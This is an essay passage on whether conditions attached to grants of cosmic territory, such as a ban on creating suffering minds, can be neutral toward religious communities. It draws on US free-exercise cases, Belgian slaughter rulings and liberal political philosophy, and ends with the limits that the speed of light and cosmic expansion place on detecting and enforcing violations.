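Critics of *Smith* object that majorities rarely ban their own customs. Congress exempted sacramental wine from Prohibition, but Oregon's drug law made no exception for sacramental peyote. Scalia accepted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put less common religions at a disadvantage, and called this unavoidable in a democracy. In 1993 Congress restored the older test by statute, but the Court later held that the statute could not bind the states.

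### A ban on one church's sacrifices

Santeria developed in Cuba, where enslaved Yoruba people from West Africa fused their religion with Catholicism. Its followers sacrifice chickens, goats and other animals to spirits and usually eat the animals afterwards. In April 1987 a Santeria church leased land in Hialeah, Florida. The city council held an emergency session in June, and by September it had passed four ordinances against animal sacrifice and related slaughter. The ordinances defined sacrifice mainly as the unnecessary killing of an animal in a ritual "not for the primary purpose of food consumption". The city claimed to be preventing cruelty and protecting public health.

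In *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down city ordinances against animal sacrifice that two lower courts had upheld. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion compared the killing the city banned with the killing it allowed. Residents could fish, poison rats and have unwanted pets put down, and a Florida court had accepted the use of live rabbits to train greyhounds. The ordinances also appeared to exempt kosher slaughter. The city argued that killing animals for food was obviously important and pest control obviously justified, but it could not explain why religion alone should bear the burden. Kennedy concluded that this was a prohibition society "is prepared to impose upon [Santeria worshippers], but not upon itself".

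The ordinances were also broader than their purposes required. Hialeah could have regulated the disposal of carcasses, the care of captive animals or the method of slaughter. Its lawyer conceded that a Santeria sacrifice would be illegal even in a licensed and inspected slaughterhouse. The trial judge had thought narrower rules would be unenforceable because Santeria is secretive, but Kennedy doubted that a city unable to stop people from dumping carcasses in public could stop them from killing animals in private. Grantors who can't see which private computers contain victims may find the trial judge's argument tempting. Before they ban all large private computers, they should have to show that such a ban would be easier to enforce than a ban on the suffering itself.

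Kennedy also relied on officials' remarks at the June meeting. The council president asked, "What can we do to prevent the Church from opening?", and the police chaplain called Santeria an abomination. Kennedy took this as evidence that the council had acted because of the harm to Santeria and not merely in spite of it. Only one other justice joined that part of his opinion. Scalia, who agreed with the result, thought judges should look at what a law does, not at the motives of those who voted for it. He had a point, since bigots can learn to keep quiet, and a good rule can have bigoted supporters. Hostile speeches are still a reason to examine a rule's exceptions closely.

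### How exceptions undo a general rule

Two decisions in 2021 made general applicability much harder to prove. In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, the city had stopped referring foster children to a Catholic agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's standard contract let an official grant exceptions to its ban on discrimination, although no official had ever granted one. All nine justices sided with the agency, six of them on the ground that the policy was not generally applicable. They reasoned that the power to make exceptions was enough, because it lets an official decide whose reasons deserve one. The American Constitution Society's *The Radical Uncertainty of Free Exercise Principles* calls this ground "narrow and questionable".

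In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to block California's pandemic limit of three households per home gathering, as it applied to worship. The limit covered secular parties as well as prayer meetings, but hair salons, cinemas and indoor restaurants could host more households. The Court held that a rule triggers strict scrutiny whenever it treats *any* comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to whatever the government is trying to protect, regardless of why people take part.

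Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the obvious comparison was with secular gatherings in homes, which California limited in the same way. She wrote that the law does not require a state to "equally treat apples and watermelons". She added that the state's health experts had testified, without contradiction, that people at home talk for longer, in smaller and worse ventilated rooms, and are less likely to wear masks. The choice of comparison almost decides the outcome in a case like this. *Individualized Exemptions, Vaccine Mandates, and the New Free Exercise Clause* (2022) argues that *Fulton* had turned free exercise into an expansive right to equality, arguably a more drastic change than going back to the law before *Smith*.

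If a rule against suffering minds had a list of exceptions, it would be vulnerable under both decisions. Exceptions for pain that people choose and can end, or for surgery with no gentler alternative, depend on the victim's situation, so any community can use them. An exception for unaltered human childbirth covers a custom that the drafters happen to know and value. A community with an equally painful rite could reasonably ask why its rite is missing from the list. A council that could waive the rule for "good cause" would be worse. A judge who updates the tests for which systems can feel also has some discretion, but that discretion is safer if every updated test applies to all communities at once.

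### American law at the end of 2026

The Supreme Court is now considering how much an exception to a rule should matter. Colorado pays for children to attend preschools that their parents choose, if each school gives all families an equal opportunity to enrol, whatever their religion, sexual orientation, income or disability. Catholic preschools want the money without admitting families who reject Catholic teaching on sex and gender. They point out that Colorado lets other preschools give priority to poor or disabled children. The state answers that those preferences fit its anti-discrimination rules, and that Catholic schools in the programme would remain free to teach their beliefs about marriage (Whitehurst and Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program*).

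A federal appeals court agreed with Colorado. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court took up the case, *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026), but declined to consider whether to overrule *Smith*. It will decide which kinds of exception or discretion stop a rule from counting as generally applicable, and whether a separate line of cases on public funding helps religious schools only when a state excludes them explicitly for being religious. The Court heard argument on 3 November, and its docket showed no decision a month later. NACo, an association of American counties, warns that the case could affect local governments' ability to enforce ordinary rules on zoning, tax and public health.

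Colorado's offer closely resembles a conditional share because it provides resources in return for conduct and sets no conditions on teaching. If the Catholic schools win on the first question, lawyers would probably advise grantors to write a rule with almost no exceptions.

The burden on the believer has also regained some importance. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents in Maryland won the right to withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. Kim argues in *The Erosion of Smith* (2025) that the Court sidestepped *Smith* by relying on *Yoder* and on the character of the burden, instead of asking whether the school's policy was neutral. On that reasoning, a community's freedom to teach its children that the forbidden act is holy would deserve stronger protection than most of its other activities.

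### Slaughter without stunning in Belgium

The closest European cases concern a rule meant to reduce suffering. European Union law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. It makes an exception for religious rites but lets member states adopt stricter rules. In 2017 Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, passed a decree requiring ritual slaughterers to stun animals too, using a reversible method that does not itself kill. Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged the decree.

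The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Flemish decree on stunning in December 2020, against the advice of its advocate general. The judges accepted that the decree limited religious freedom. But they found that it regulated one aspect of the rite without banning ritual slaughter, that scientists broadly agreed stunning was the best way to reduce suffering at the moment of death, and that believers could still import meat. The challengers had complained that Flanders let people kill animals without stunning when hunting, fishing or holding cultural and sporting events. The judges replied that cultural and sporting events produce hardly any meat, and that hunting would be meaningless if hunters had to stun their prey first.

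In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, a separate body that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, upheld the Flemish decree and a similar one from Wallonia. The Convention lists public morals, but not animal welfare, among the reasons for limiting religious practice, and the judges held that public morals can include concern for animals. They too rejected the comparison with hunters and anglers.

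Orthodox Jewish authorities, and many Muslim ones, require the animal to be healthy and uninjured when the knife touches it. They regard stunning as an injury, so for them the decree bans the rite, even if a judge calls it a limit on one aspect. Judges come close to ruling on doctrine, which Scalia had wanted courts to avoid, when they decide that a rite survives without a step its followers consider essential. Defenders of Jewish slaughter also argue that one fast cut with a flawless blade is humane, and that stunning sometimes fails in industrial slaughterhouses. Many resent the attention paid to an animal's last seconds in countries where factory farms may keep it in misery until then. They also remember that Switzerland banned slaughter without stunning in 1893, after a campaign in which antisemitism played a large part, and that Nazi Germany did so in 1933.

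The Belgian decrees do fairly well by the standards of the Hialeah case. They require religious slaughterers to do roughly what other slaughterhouses already do, and they don't regulate the purpose of the killing. They would have more trouble under *Tandon* because they exempt hunting. A badly shot deer may suffer as much as an unstunned sheep, and the hunter's reasons would be irrelevant. The fact that the decrees allow imports of meat from unstunned animals is also a weak defence for anyone who mainly wants less suffering, since those animals still die unstunned in another country. A ban on extreme suffering would likewise spare nobody if a community could pay its neighbours to inflict it.

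### A checklist for grantors

These cases suggest four questions that anyone could ask about a conduct condition:

| Question | Main cases | Warning sign in a grant |
|---|---|---|
| What did the drafters say, and what do the events suggest they wanted? | Hialeah | They wrote the rule only after one particular community applied |
| Do they also ban comparable harm by the majority? | Hialeah, *Tandon* | Their own farms or simulations escape the rule |
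| Can officials make exceptions at their discretion? | *Fulton* | A council can waive the rule for "good cause" |
| Would a narrower rule protect the victims? | *Sherbert*, Hialeah, Belgium | The rule bans a whole activity because some of it causes suffering |

Suppose a civilisation that still raises tens of billions of animals a year in factory farms forbids everyone else to create suffering minds. It could answer three of the questions well by writing the rule before it knew who would apply, denying officials any power to waive it, and banning only experiences below a stated level. The second question would be much harder to answer, because its farmers breed animals on purpose and know that many of them will be in pain. Some chickens grow so fast that their legs fail.

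The grantors might answer that people need food. Hialeah said much the same about its slaughterhouses, and a community that wants to punish sinners will insist that justice matters more than cheap meat. The grantors might also claim that chickens feel too little to count. That could be true, but they would have to test chickens by the same indicators they apply to other communities' software. If they set the limit on suffering just high enough to permit their own farms, they would be gerrymandering the rule, as Hialeah did with its definition of sacrifice. Their best reply is that a simulated hell could be far larger and more intense than any farm. This would justify a harsher penalty for building a hell, and perhaps more urgent enforcement, but it wouldn't exempt any farm whose animals suffer more than the limit allows.

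In the Hialeah case, Justice Kennedy wrote that a government's interest in preventing a harm is not compelling if the government leaves comparable harm alone. A judge who applied this literally would strike down the ban because the grantors let chickens suffer for their food, and the builders of a hell could go ahead. The grantors' hypocrisy is good evidence about their motives, but the minds in the hell would suffer just as much whatever those motives were. A better remedy would keep the ban in force and give the grantors a deadline for obeying it themselves. The US Supreme Court did something similar in a 2017 citizenship case, when it remedied unequal treatment of mothers and fathers by applying the stricter requirement to both in future.

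A civilisation that closed its factory farms could answer all four questions well. The community that wants to punish sinners would still lose nearly everything it hoped for, and philosophers disagree about whether a rule with that effect can be neutral.

### Without a shared court

Hialeah's council lost because a court outside the city's control could void its ordinances, and because the city accepted that court's authority. Grantors who divide up space might write the rule, accuse others of breaking it and judge the accusation themselves. They could let each side appoint some members of a tribunal, but the members would still need a shared idea of what counts as a compelling interest. Americans and Belgians took theirs from constitutions and treaties that predated the dispute, whereas a new community may share no document with the grantors except the grant.

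The grantors could partly make up for this by holding their own territory under the same condition, with the same tribunal and the same penalties. They would have a selfish reason to define suffering fairly, because they could lose a galaxy under a careless or slanted definition. This works only if someone can take territory from them, and the strongest party in any settlement is the hardest to punish.

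Courts also hear only from people who can come to them. The Santeria church existed, had a lawyer and could show what the ordinances did to it. Communities that have not yet formed cannot challenge a rule that will bind them, and the minds that the rule protects cannot defend it, so somebody would have to represent both.

American judges have also kept changing the test. A permanent charter that copied it in 1970 would have offered exemptions to believers, and one written in 1995 would have offered almost none. Under a 2022 charter, a single favoured exception could have invalidated the rule. The Supreme Court can correct its own precedents, but a ship that has already left may be too far away to receive a revised charter.

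## Judging whether a neutral rule still excludes when it removes a central aim

A community that wants to punish sinners could receive a galaxy under a rule that meets every standard a court could set, yet be able to achieve about a tenth of what it hoped for there, according to the invented figures used earlier. Its members might say that the rule still excludes them, despite the size of the grant. Whether their complaint is fair depends on whether a rule can be neutral when its effects are so unequal.

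### Neutral aims and unequal effects

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished *neutrality of aim* from *neutrality of effect*. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't set out to favour any particular view of how to live, and neutral in effect if it has no influence on which views gain or lose followers. Rawls thought that a just state could achieve the first but that no state could achieve the second. Merely letting people leave their religion, for example, makes it harder for strict religions to survive. He accepted that some ways of life would die out under fair institutions and didn't think this made the institutions unfair.

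Rawls distinguished ways of life that degrade other people, such as those built on slavery, from those that simply fail to attract enough followers. A simulated hell belongs with slavery because it cannot exist without victims. A planet of wild animals is harder to classify because the people who want it don't want anyone to suffer but know that many of the animals will.

The British political philosopher Brian Barry defended unequal effects more bluntly in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He argued that nearly every law burdens some people more than others. Speed limits bother only people who like to drive fast, and a law against rape restricts only people who would otherwise commit it. He concluded that an unequal burden is not in itself evidence of unfairness. Barry also thought that exemptions are usually a mistake, because a law with a good enough reason behind it should bind everyone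 and a law without one should be repealed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), Barry held that justice requires a reasonable range of equal opportunities, and that religion affects only which of them a person is willing to take. For example, a man whose religion forbids driving has the opportunity to drive but declines it, whereas a blind man lacks that opportunity. On this view, the community that wants to punish sinners has the same opportunities as its neighbours, such as filling its galaxy with farms or cathedrals, even if it doesn't want to take them.

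Barry's choice between binding everyone and repealing the law is too simple for some cases. Suppose a helmet law prevents 1,000 deaths a year, and 1 per cent of motorcyclists are Sikhs who cannot wear a helmet over a turban. Exempting them would lead to about ten more deaths a year, mostly among riders who wanted the exemption. A legislature could sensibly prefer that to a law without exemptions or no law at all. But a rule against building hells that exempted everyone who wanted to build one would protect hardly any victims. So Barry's conclusion holds in the worst cases, even if his general argument for it doesn't.

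Barry also added a qualification, which Courtois quotes in *Multiculturalism and Equal Treatment*, that people cannot complain that a law frustrates their aims if it does so "legitimately". They are responsible for what they choose from a set of options, but not usually for what the options are. Barry therefore sided with a Sikh boy whose school banned turbans, because the school couldn't show that its uniform rule was necessary. Grantors likewise cannot dismiss a complaint by saying that the community chose its beliefs. They must first justify the rule, and after that, pointing out that the beliefs were chosen adds little.

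### Who should pay for a belief

The political theorist Peter Jones divided the burdens of a belief into two kinds. An *intrinsic* burden is something the religion requires, such as fasting, and believers should bear it themselves. An *extrinsic* burden arises when a religious duty conflicts with someone else's rule. If a school bans the headscarf that a girl's faith requires, she may have to leave, although her faith doesn't require her to avoid school. Defenders of exemptions argue that justice requires other people to help with extrinsic burdens.

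Most of what a community loses under a conduct condition is an extrinsic burden, because it comes from the grantors' rule. But a law against murder imposes the same kind of burden on someone whose religion demands human sacrifice. Jones's distinction identifies burdens that other people might have to share, but it doesn't settle whether they should share them when the belief requires a victim.

Bhikhu Parekh, another political theorist, rejected Barry's account of opportunity, arguing that whether something is an opportunity depends partly on the person. An option that someone could take only by betraying their deepest commitments may not be an opportunity for them. *Equal treatment and exemptions* (McGann 2012) explains why such commitments differ from expensive tastes. Someone who can't afford fine claret can buy a cheaper wine. But the cost of holding a belief is no reason to think it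 false, so a believer can't rationally give it up to save money. Acting against the belief can also destroy self-respect.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a religion as a choice like any other, but it may not help the community that wants to punish sinners. McGann defends exemptions only from rules that make people choose between their commitments and goods that justice entitles everyone to, such as education. Bans that apply even in private raise a separate question about the limits of toleration. If the grantors forbid suffering minds only on territory they hand out, their condition is more like the helmet law, about which an English judge observed that "No one is bound to ride a motor cycle." McGann's argument no longer applies if they forbid suffering minds everywhere, so widening the ban strengthens the grantors' position. That is fair if the wider ban also binds the grantors.

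Courtois bases exemptions on respect for people who act on what they believe is a religious or secular duty. This would help settlers who think they are obliged to spread life more than settlers who merely love forests. But Courtois draws on the philosopher Paul Bou-Habib, who holds that an exemption may not deprive other people of an equal opportunity for wellbeing. That would rule out an exemption for a community that creates a mind in order to torment it, because the mind would have no such opportunity.

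The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that a state can do without an official religion but not without an official language, so it always favours some cultures and owes the others something in return. He thinks peoples whom a state absorbed by force have the strongest claims, and immigrants who chose to come have weaker ones. Communities that live under the grantors' rules only because the grantors reached space first look more like the conquered peoples. But Kymlicka supports only rights that protect a group from outsiders, and rejects a group's claims to restrict its own members. Tormenting minds inside the community's territory would be an extreme form of such restriction.

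Chandran Kukathas would interfere with communities much less. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that the state should neither help cultural groups nor try to reform them, as long as individuals may form and leave associations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Barry under "negative universalism", although Barry wants one law for everyone and Kukathas wants very little common law. Kukathas accepts that his approach would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate, deny them ordinary medical care or inflict cruel punishments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this abandons autonomy and equality.

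Kukathas offers the best defence for a community that wants to build a hell, which is that grantors able to police every galaxy could also impose their own mistakes everywhere. But his theory, like Nozick's, relies on a freedom to leave that minds built for punishment would not have. Young children can't easily leave either, and he tolerates some mistreatment of them, so a determined follower could extend the same tolerance to digital minds, though few people would find the theory more attractive as a result.

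### When only one community performs the act

"A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews," Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 1993 case about abortion protests. Hardly anyone else wears a yarmulke, and it is hard to think of a reason for the tax except hostility to the people who do. When only one community performs an act, banning the act can have the same immediate effects as targeting the community, so a promise to respect its members' beliefs is little comfort to them.

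If only one community builds hells, a rule against hells also burdens that community alone. But people with no opinion of the community could still support the rule for the sake of the victims, which distinguishes it from disguised exclusion. Anyone looking for disguised exclusion therefore needs a test other than counting the people a rule affects.

### Three tests and their mistakes

One test is to set a floor, perhaps 20 per cent, and count a rule as disguised exclusion if it leaves a community with less of what it values than that. This would at least force the grantors to notice how much they were taking. But the ban on hells would count as disguised exclusion, because it leaves the community that wants to punish sinners with about 10 per cent, even though the grantors have disguised nothing. The test would also miss some spiteful rules. Suppose the grantors dislike a small sect and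 forbid its harmless burial rite, hoping that the sect will refuse the grant. If the rite accounts for 5 per cent of what the sect wants, the sect retains 95 per cent and the rule easily passes.

A floor also favours single-minded communities. Suppose two communities want to build identical hells, but one gives its hell 95 per cent of the weight among its aims and the other gives it 50 per cent. If a rule bans both hells and neither community accepts a substitute, only the first falls below the floor and has grounds for complaint.

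A rule passes the second test if the community could accept its justification. If the members had to actually accept it, a community that considers agony just could veto any ban on agony. Philosophers therefore usually ask what *reasonable* people could accept. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, describes a version called *neutrality of justification*, which most prominent defenders of liberal neutrality prefer to neutrality of effect. The reasons for a law must be strong enough without relying on controversial claims about what gives life meaning, ultimate human nature, or our relationship to reality as a whole. All reasonable members of society must also be able to appreciate the force of those reasons.

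The claim that severe pain is bad for whoever feels it would probably pass this test, but the claim that a computer program feels pain might not. A community that believes only creatures with souls can feel would object that the ban on simulated torment depends on a controversial claim about human nature. The ban would then fail the test, even if the program does feel pain and the ban protects it.

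The grantors could argue instead that nobody can be certain software feels nothing, so everyone should avoid the risk. Someone with doubts might accept this, but a firm believer in souls would not. The grantors could then call the believer unreasonable, but a majority that decides who counts as reasonable can make almost any rule pass the test.

The third test is whether the grantors would accept a similar rule against themselves. Calabresi argues in the *Yale Law Journal* for a related test for fundamental rights that the US Constitution does not specifically protect. Under this test, courts would strike down a law that infringes these rights if it burdens only some people and leaves the majority's rights alone. The legal scholar Brown likewise asks whether lawmakers would accept the burdens they impose on others.

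This test fails when the grantors don't want to do what they forbid. A civilisation of uploaded minds could ban pregnancy everywhere, including among its own members, and none of them would miss it. In a stricter version, the grantors would consider whether they would give up something they valued as much as other people value having children, for an equally good reason. But people tend to overestimate what they would give up when the sacrifice is hypothetical.

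The stricter version can also condemn a good rule. If the grantors learned that children born in space suffer as badly and as often as young wild animals do, and kept having children anyway, they would show that they cared more about their own aims than about victims. But their ban on seeding planets with wildlife would still spare animals just as much suffering.

The tests partly correct for one another's errors. The ban on burial rites passes the floor test but has no justification that the sect could accept. The ban on pregnancy passes the third test but would push many communities that want ordinary families below the floor. If a rule fails any of the tests, that is a good reason to demand an explanation from the grantors, but none of the tests is reliable enough to settle the matter.

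### When the minority is right

A majority could follow its procedures honestly and still forbid something very valuable. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban "the very highest goods", much as drug laws arguably forbid the best goods that money can buy from a hedonist's point of view. A majority could likewise ban the most valuable use of a galaxy because it didn't particularly want it, even if a minority had correctly identified that use as the best.

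The majority might not understand what it was forbidding. Forethought suggests that the best experiences could be so alien that most people could never have them, just as a bat cannot understand what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Voters might also support a ban to show loyalty to their own side, without considering the reasons for it. The third test gives the minority no protection here, since the majority would give up an experience it didn't want. The second test might not help either if the minority cannot explain what makes the experience good.

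The danger depends on what the grantors ban. Suppose they think a forbidden activity has a 1 per cent chance of being very good, worth *g* for each unit of resources, and a 99 per cent chance of doing harm *h*. The ban loses value on average if 0.01*g* is greater than 0.99*h*. If the grantors merely find the activity distasteful and *h* is 0.1, the ban loses value when *g* is above about 10. If the activity appears to be torment and *h* is 10, *g* would have to be above 990. These figures are invented, and grantors choosing real ones would again have to put different moral views on a common scale. Still, they have much more reason to tolerate what merely disgusts them than what appears to torture someone.

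A narrow ban on severe, unchosen suffering is therefore less likely to destroy an unrecognised good than a ban on strange minds or unfamiliar pleasures. But an inspector could mistake an unfamiliar mind's intense, welcome experience for agony, especially when using instruments calibrated on human emotions. It would help to hold the kind of dialogue Parekh recommends for cultural disagreements, which starts from a society's existing constitutional and legal values but leaves them open to challenge. The minority could describe the experience, explain why the instruments misread it and perhaps invite volunteers to try it. Sceptics might reply that trying it had altered the volunteers' judgement, as they sometimes say about people who return enthusiastic from a psychedelic trip.

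### Compensation for a lost aim

Grantors could compensate a community for the loss of its central aim by offering it more territory. If the community values territory in proportion to its size and retains 10 per cent of what it wanted, it would need 10 times as much territory to do as well as it would have done without the rule. If it retains 5 per cent, it would need 20 times as much, and if it retains nothing, no amount would be enough. The communities with the worst aims would often receive the most territory, so the grantors would again be rewarding people for having worse aims.

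McGann gives a further reason not to divide resources according to how much people's aims require. Suppose Smith and Jones have $100 to share, and Smith wants something that costs $60 while Jones wants something that costs $40. Giving each the price of what he wants seems fair, but if they later change their minds, Smith can afford what Jones wanted and Jones can't afford what Smith wanted. Similarly, a community that received ten galaxies to make up for a forbidden hell would still have all ten if its grandchildren lost interest in punishment.

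American property law suggests a more limited kind of compensation. The government must pay for land that it takes to build a road, but generally not when it stops an owner from using land in a way that poisons the neighbours. By the same reasoning, the grantors owe nothing for forbidding torment, which nobody had a right to inflict. But they may owe something to people whose plans are harmless if they forbid those plans to make enforcement easier. For example, if they ban all large private computers because they can't tell which ones contain victims, mathematicians who only wanted to search for prime numbers must give up their plans for everyone else's security.

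Moreau, in *Indirect Discrimination*, separates responsibility for the cost of correcting such a disadvantage from blame for causing it. The grantors could therefore compensate the mathematicians without admitting wrongdoing. But Moreau thinks people who discriminate indirectly are often also to blame, because they have been negligent. Grantors who never looked for a narrower rule would have trouble denying that they were negligent.

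Compensation addresses a complaint about unequal resources, but some communities object to something else. A believer who thinks God commands him to punish sinners objects that the grantors are stopping him from doing his duty, and he would feel just as disobedient if they gave him another galaxy. If self-respect depends on honoring such commitments, as McGann argues, he may find the offer of compensation insulting.

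Helping a community pursue its aim without victims would sometimes work better than giving it extra territory. For example, the grantors could pay for research into ecosystems without severe suffering, which would bring people who want to seed planets closer to what they originally wanted. Such help would encourage people much less to claim terrible desires, but the grantors may have none to offer someone who believes that sinners must suffer.

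### Good reasons and hidden ones

A share that is nearly useless to a community may still be the fairest one available. Trispiotis's *Religious Freedom and Religious Antidiscrimination* bases religious freedom on *ethical independence*, which allows the state to limit liberty for some reasons, such as protecting others from harm, but not for others, such as the majority's bias. If the grantors forbid a community to build a hell because they want to protect its victims, they exclude that community in effect, but for a good reason. They should state both the exclusion and the reason, and not claim that the share leaves the community free to live by its own values. The community can then dispute the reason, perhaps by offering evidence that the minds inside the hell would feel nothing.

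If the grantors act on one reason and announce another, the community might disprove the stated reason and find the ban still in place. Suppose nature lovers design animals that never suffer severely and ask again for permission to seed a planet. Grantors who had objected only to the suffering should now agree. If they instead object that wilderness is a waste of planets, the nature lovers have reason to suspect that this was the objection all along.

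A continued refusal isn't always dishonest, because cautious grantors may doubt that the new animals are free of severe suffering. Grantors should state in the original grant what evidence would persuade them to lift the ban, so that such doubts are harder to use as an excuse.

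## Seeing and answering a violation across interstellar distances

A community may accept a condition on its conduct, settle around another star, and then violate the condition. The grantors could respond only after finding out, and the speed of light limits how soon they could do either.

### How long an answer takes

News of a violation at distance *d* takes *d*/*c* to arrive, where *c* is now the speed of light. If the grantors immediately send ships at speed *s*, the ships take another *d*/*s* to get there. The table is for ships that travel at 90 per cent of light speed, far faster than any yet built.

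| Place of the violation | Distance in light-years | News arrives after | Ships arrive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun | 4.24 | 4.24 years | 9 years |
| A distant part of the Milky Way | 50,000 | 50,000 years | 106,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 5.3 million years |

Some criminal cases take at least nine years, but a digital mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience that wait as 9,000 years. If the response had to travel by ship at 10 per cent of light speed, the wait at Proxima Centauri would be 47 years.

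A community watching for the ships would see their launch before they arrived, because the light would get there first. The warning would be almost six months for settlers at Proxima Centauri and about 280,000 years for settlers in Andromeda. The settlers would also know when they had broken the rule, so they could start preparing long before the ships set out.

Someone closer to the violation could respond sooner. But Forethought asks whose job it would be to punish an aggressor, since the task could be difficult and take many resources, and the inhabitants of every nearby galaxy would rather stay out of it and strengthen their own defences.

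### Where no answer can arrive

For the most distant settlements, the wait would never end, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate and light that leaves today will never reach galaxies that are far enough away. The limit is the *cosmic event horizon*, which *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) defines as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts it at about 16.5 billion light-years, measured by how far apart galaxies are today. The limit for a round trip is half that, even at the speed of light.

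Founding a settlement uses up some of this range. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) starts with the distance to the horizon and, for each stage of a mission, subtracts the distance light could have covered in the same time. If a civilisation expands at close to light speed, settlements in seven-eighths of the volume it finally occupies can never send a signal home. At 26 per cent of light speed, the fraction is half.

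The same budget can cover a response. Let *v* be the settlers' speed and *s* the speed of the ships that follow, both as fractions of light speed. Settling at distance *R* uses *R*/*v* of the budget, reporting a violation uses *R*, and sending ships uses *R*/*s*. If both speeds are 0.9, the total stays within budget only when *R* is below about 5.2 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 per cent of the volume the settlers could eventually reach. Both figures assume that the settlers break the rule on the day they arrive, and the range shrinks if they wait.

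Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off our Local Group, which contains the Milky Way, Andromeda and a few dozen smaller galaxies, from every other group. Most minds might live after that, because computation could take less energy as the universe cools. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computation as it can now, although hardware may not work at such low temperatures and some researchers question the benefit of waiting. A community that wanted to punish as many sinners as possible would therefore have a practical reason to delay its hell until no one from another group of galaxies could intervene.

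The horizon exists only if the acceleration continues, and recent surveys of galaxies suggest that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, may be weakening. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) fitted one model to the data and found a 93.8 per cent probability that expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse. The result depends heavily on the choice of model and starting assumptions, and the best single fit did not lead to a collapse. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) describes a collapse as a "remote possibility". If expansion merely stopped accelerating, signals could eventually reach any galaxy, but ships would still need millions of years to get to Andromeda.

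### What a telescope could show

Computers turn the energy they use into heat, which they must shed. If a community used all the light of a star like the Sun, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, a distant observer would see a star that was dim in visible light but bright in infrared. The observer could also estimate the maximum rate of computation. At room temperature, Landauer's principle would allow about 10<sup>47</sup> bit erasures a second.

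None of this would show what the computers were running. A trillion tormented minds would give off the same heat as a trillion happy ones that needed the same computing power. If a hell used only a millionth of the star's energy, nobody could pick out its heat from the rest.

Forethought uses a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda to illustrate the problem. Earl agrees to devote some resources to *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From space, a computer running copies of Earl would probably look much like one running hedonium, so Earl cannot tell whether Andy has kept his promise. Andy could send letters from the copies, but he would need to run only one copy to write them. Grantors who want to know whether Andy is running a hell face the same difficulty.

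Wildlife would be somewhat easier to detect. A telescope might find oxygen in the air of a seeded planet, but a planet with only plants, which would be permitted, could have oxygen too. Detecting animals that eat the plants would require a far better instrument.

A patient community could also hide the heat from its grantors, using a method Ord describes for how an expanding alien civilisation could remain unnoticed. The civilisation would postpone visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer reach anyone outside its territory. Waiting might waste little of a galaxy's energy, because starlight is only a small part of it.

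### Why tit-for-tat weakens with distance

People often keep agreements without a court because each side can stop cooperating if the other cheats. This works only if a cheater loses more later than it gains before the other side finds out.

Suppose that Earl and Andy each gain *b* a year from the other's cooperation and give up *k* a year to cooperate themselves. If Andy cheats, he saves *k* a year, but Earl finds out after *T* years and stops cooperating for good. If Andy discounts the future at a rate *r* a year, he does better to keep his promise only when *b*e<sup>−*rT*</sup> is greater than *k*. If *b* is twice *k*, *rT* must be below 0.69. A partner at Proxima Centauri would then keep the agreement even if he discounted the future by 16 per cent a year, but Andy, in Andromeda, would keep it only if his rate were below about one part in 3.6 million a year.

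The discount rate includes the chance that the arrangement will end for some other reason. Even if Andy were perfectly patient, a one in a million chance each year that Earl's civilisation would collapse or change its values would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Forethought adds that news of the cheating would take even longer to reach Andy's other possible trading partners, so he could keep making deals with those who had not heard.

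A very patient and stable community might still cooperate, since a few million years matter little if it expects to last for trillions. But it could exchange only a limited number of messages. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, can exchange at most about 2,770 messages, counting both directions. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, the limit is about 70. In the standard game-theory argument, two selfish parties who know which exchange will be the last have no reason to cooperate in it, which removes their reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. This argument is weaker if they are uncertain which exchange will be the last.

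A worse flaw of tit-for-tat is that it can enforce a conduct condition only while the community wants something from the grantors, and a community with its own galaxy may want nothing. Delay also weakens the threat of taking a deposit. And even if Andy eventually regretted cheating, his victims would already have suffered for 2.5 million years.

### Supervision under the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to give private ventures "authorization and continuing supervision", and states keep jurisdiction over the ships and crews they launch, as Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*. States may also inspect one another's installations if they give reasonable notice and allow inspections in return.

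These rules would work better on the Moon than at another star. The treaty provides for visits but not for remote monitoring, and Haqq-Misra doubts that a state could send a representative that far. On a strict reading, the treaty also bans weapons beyond Earth orbit, so any ships sent to stop a violation would have to be unarmed.

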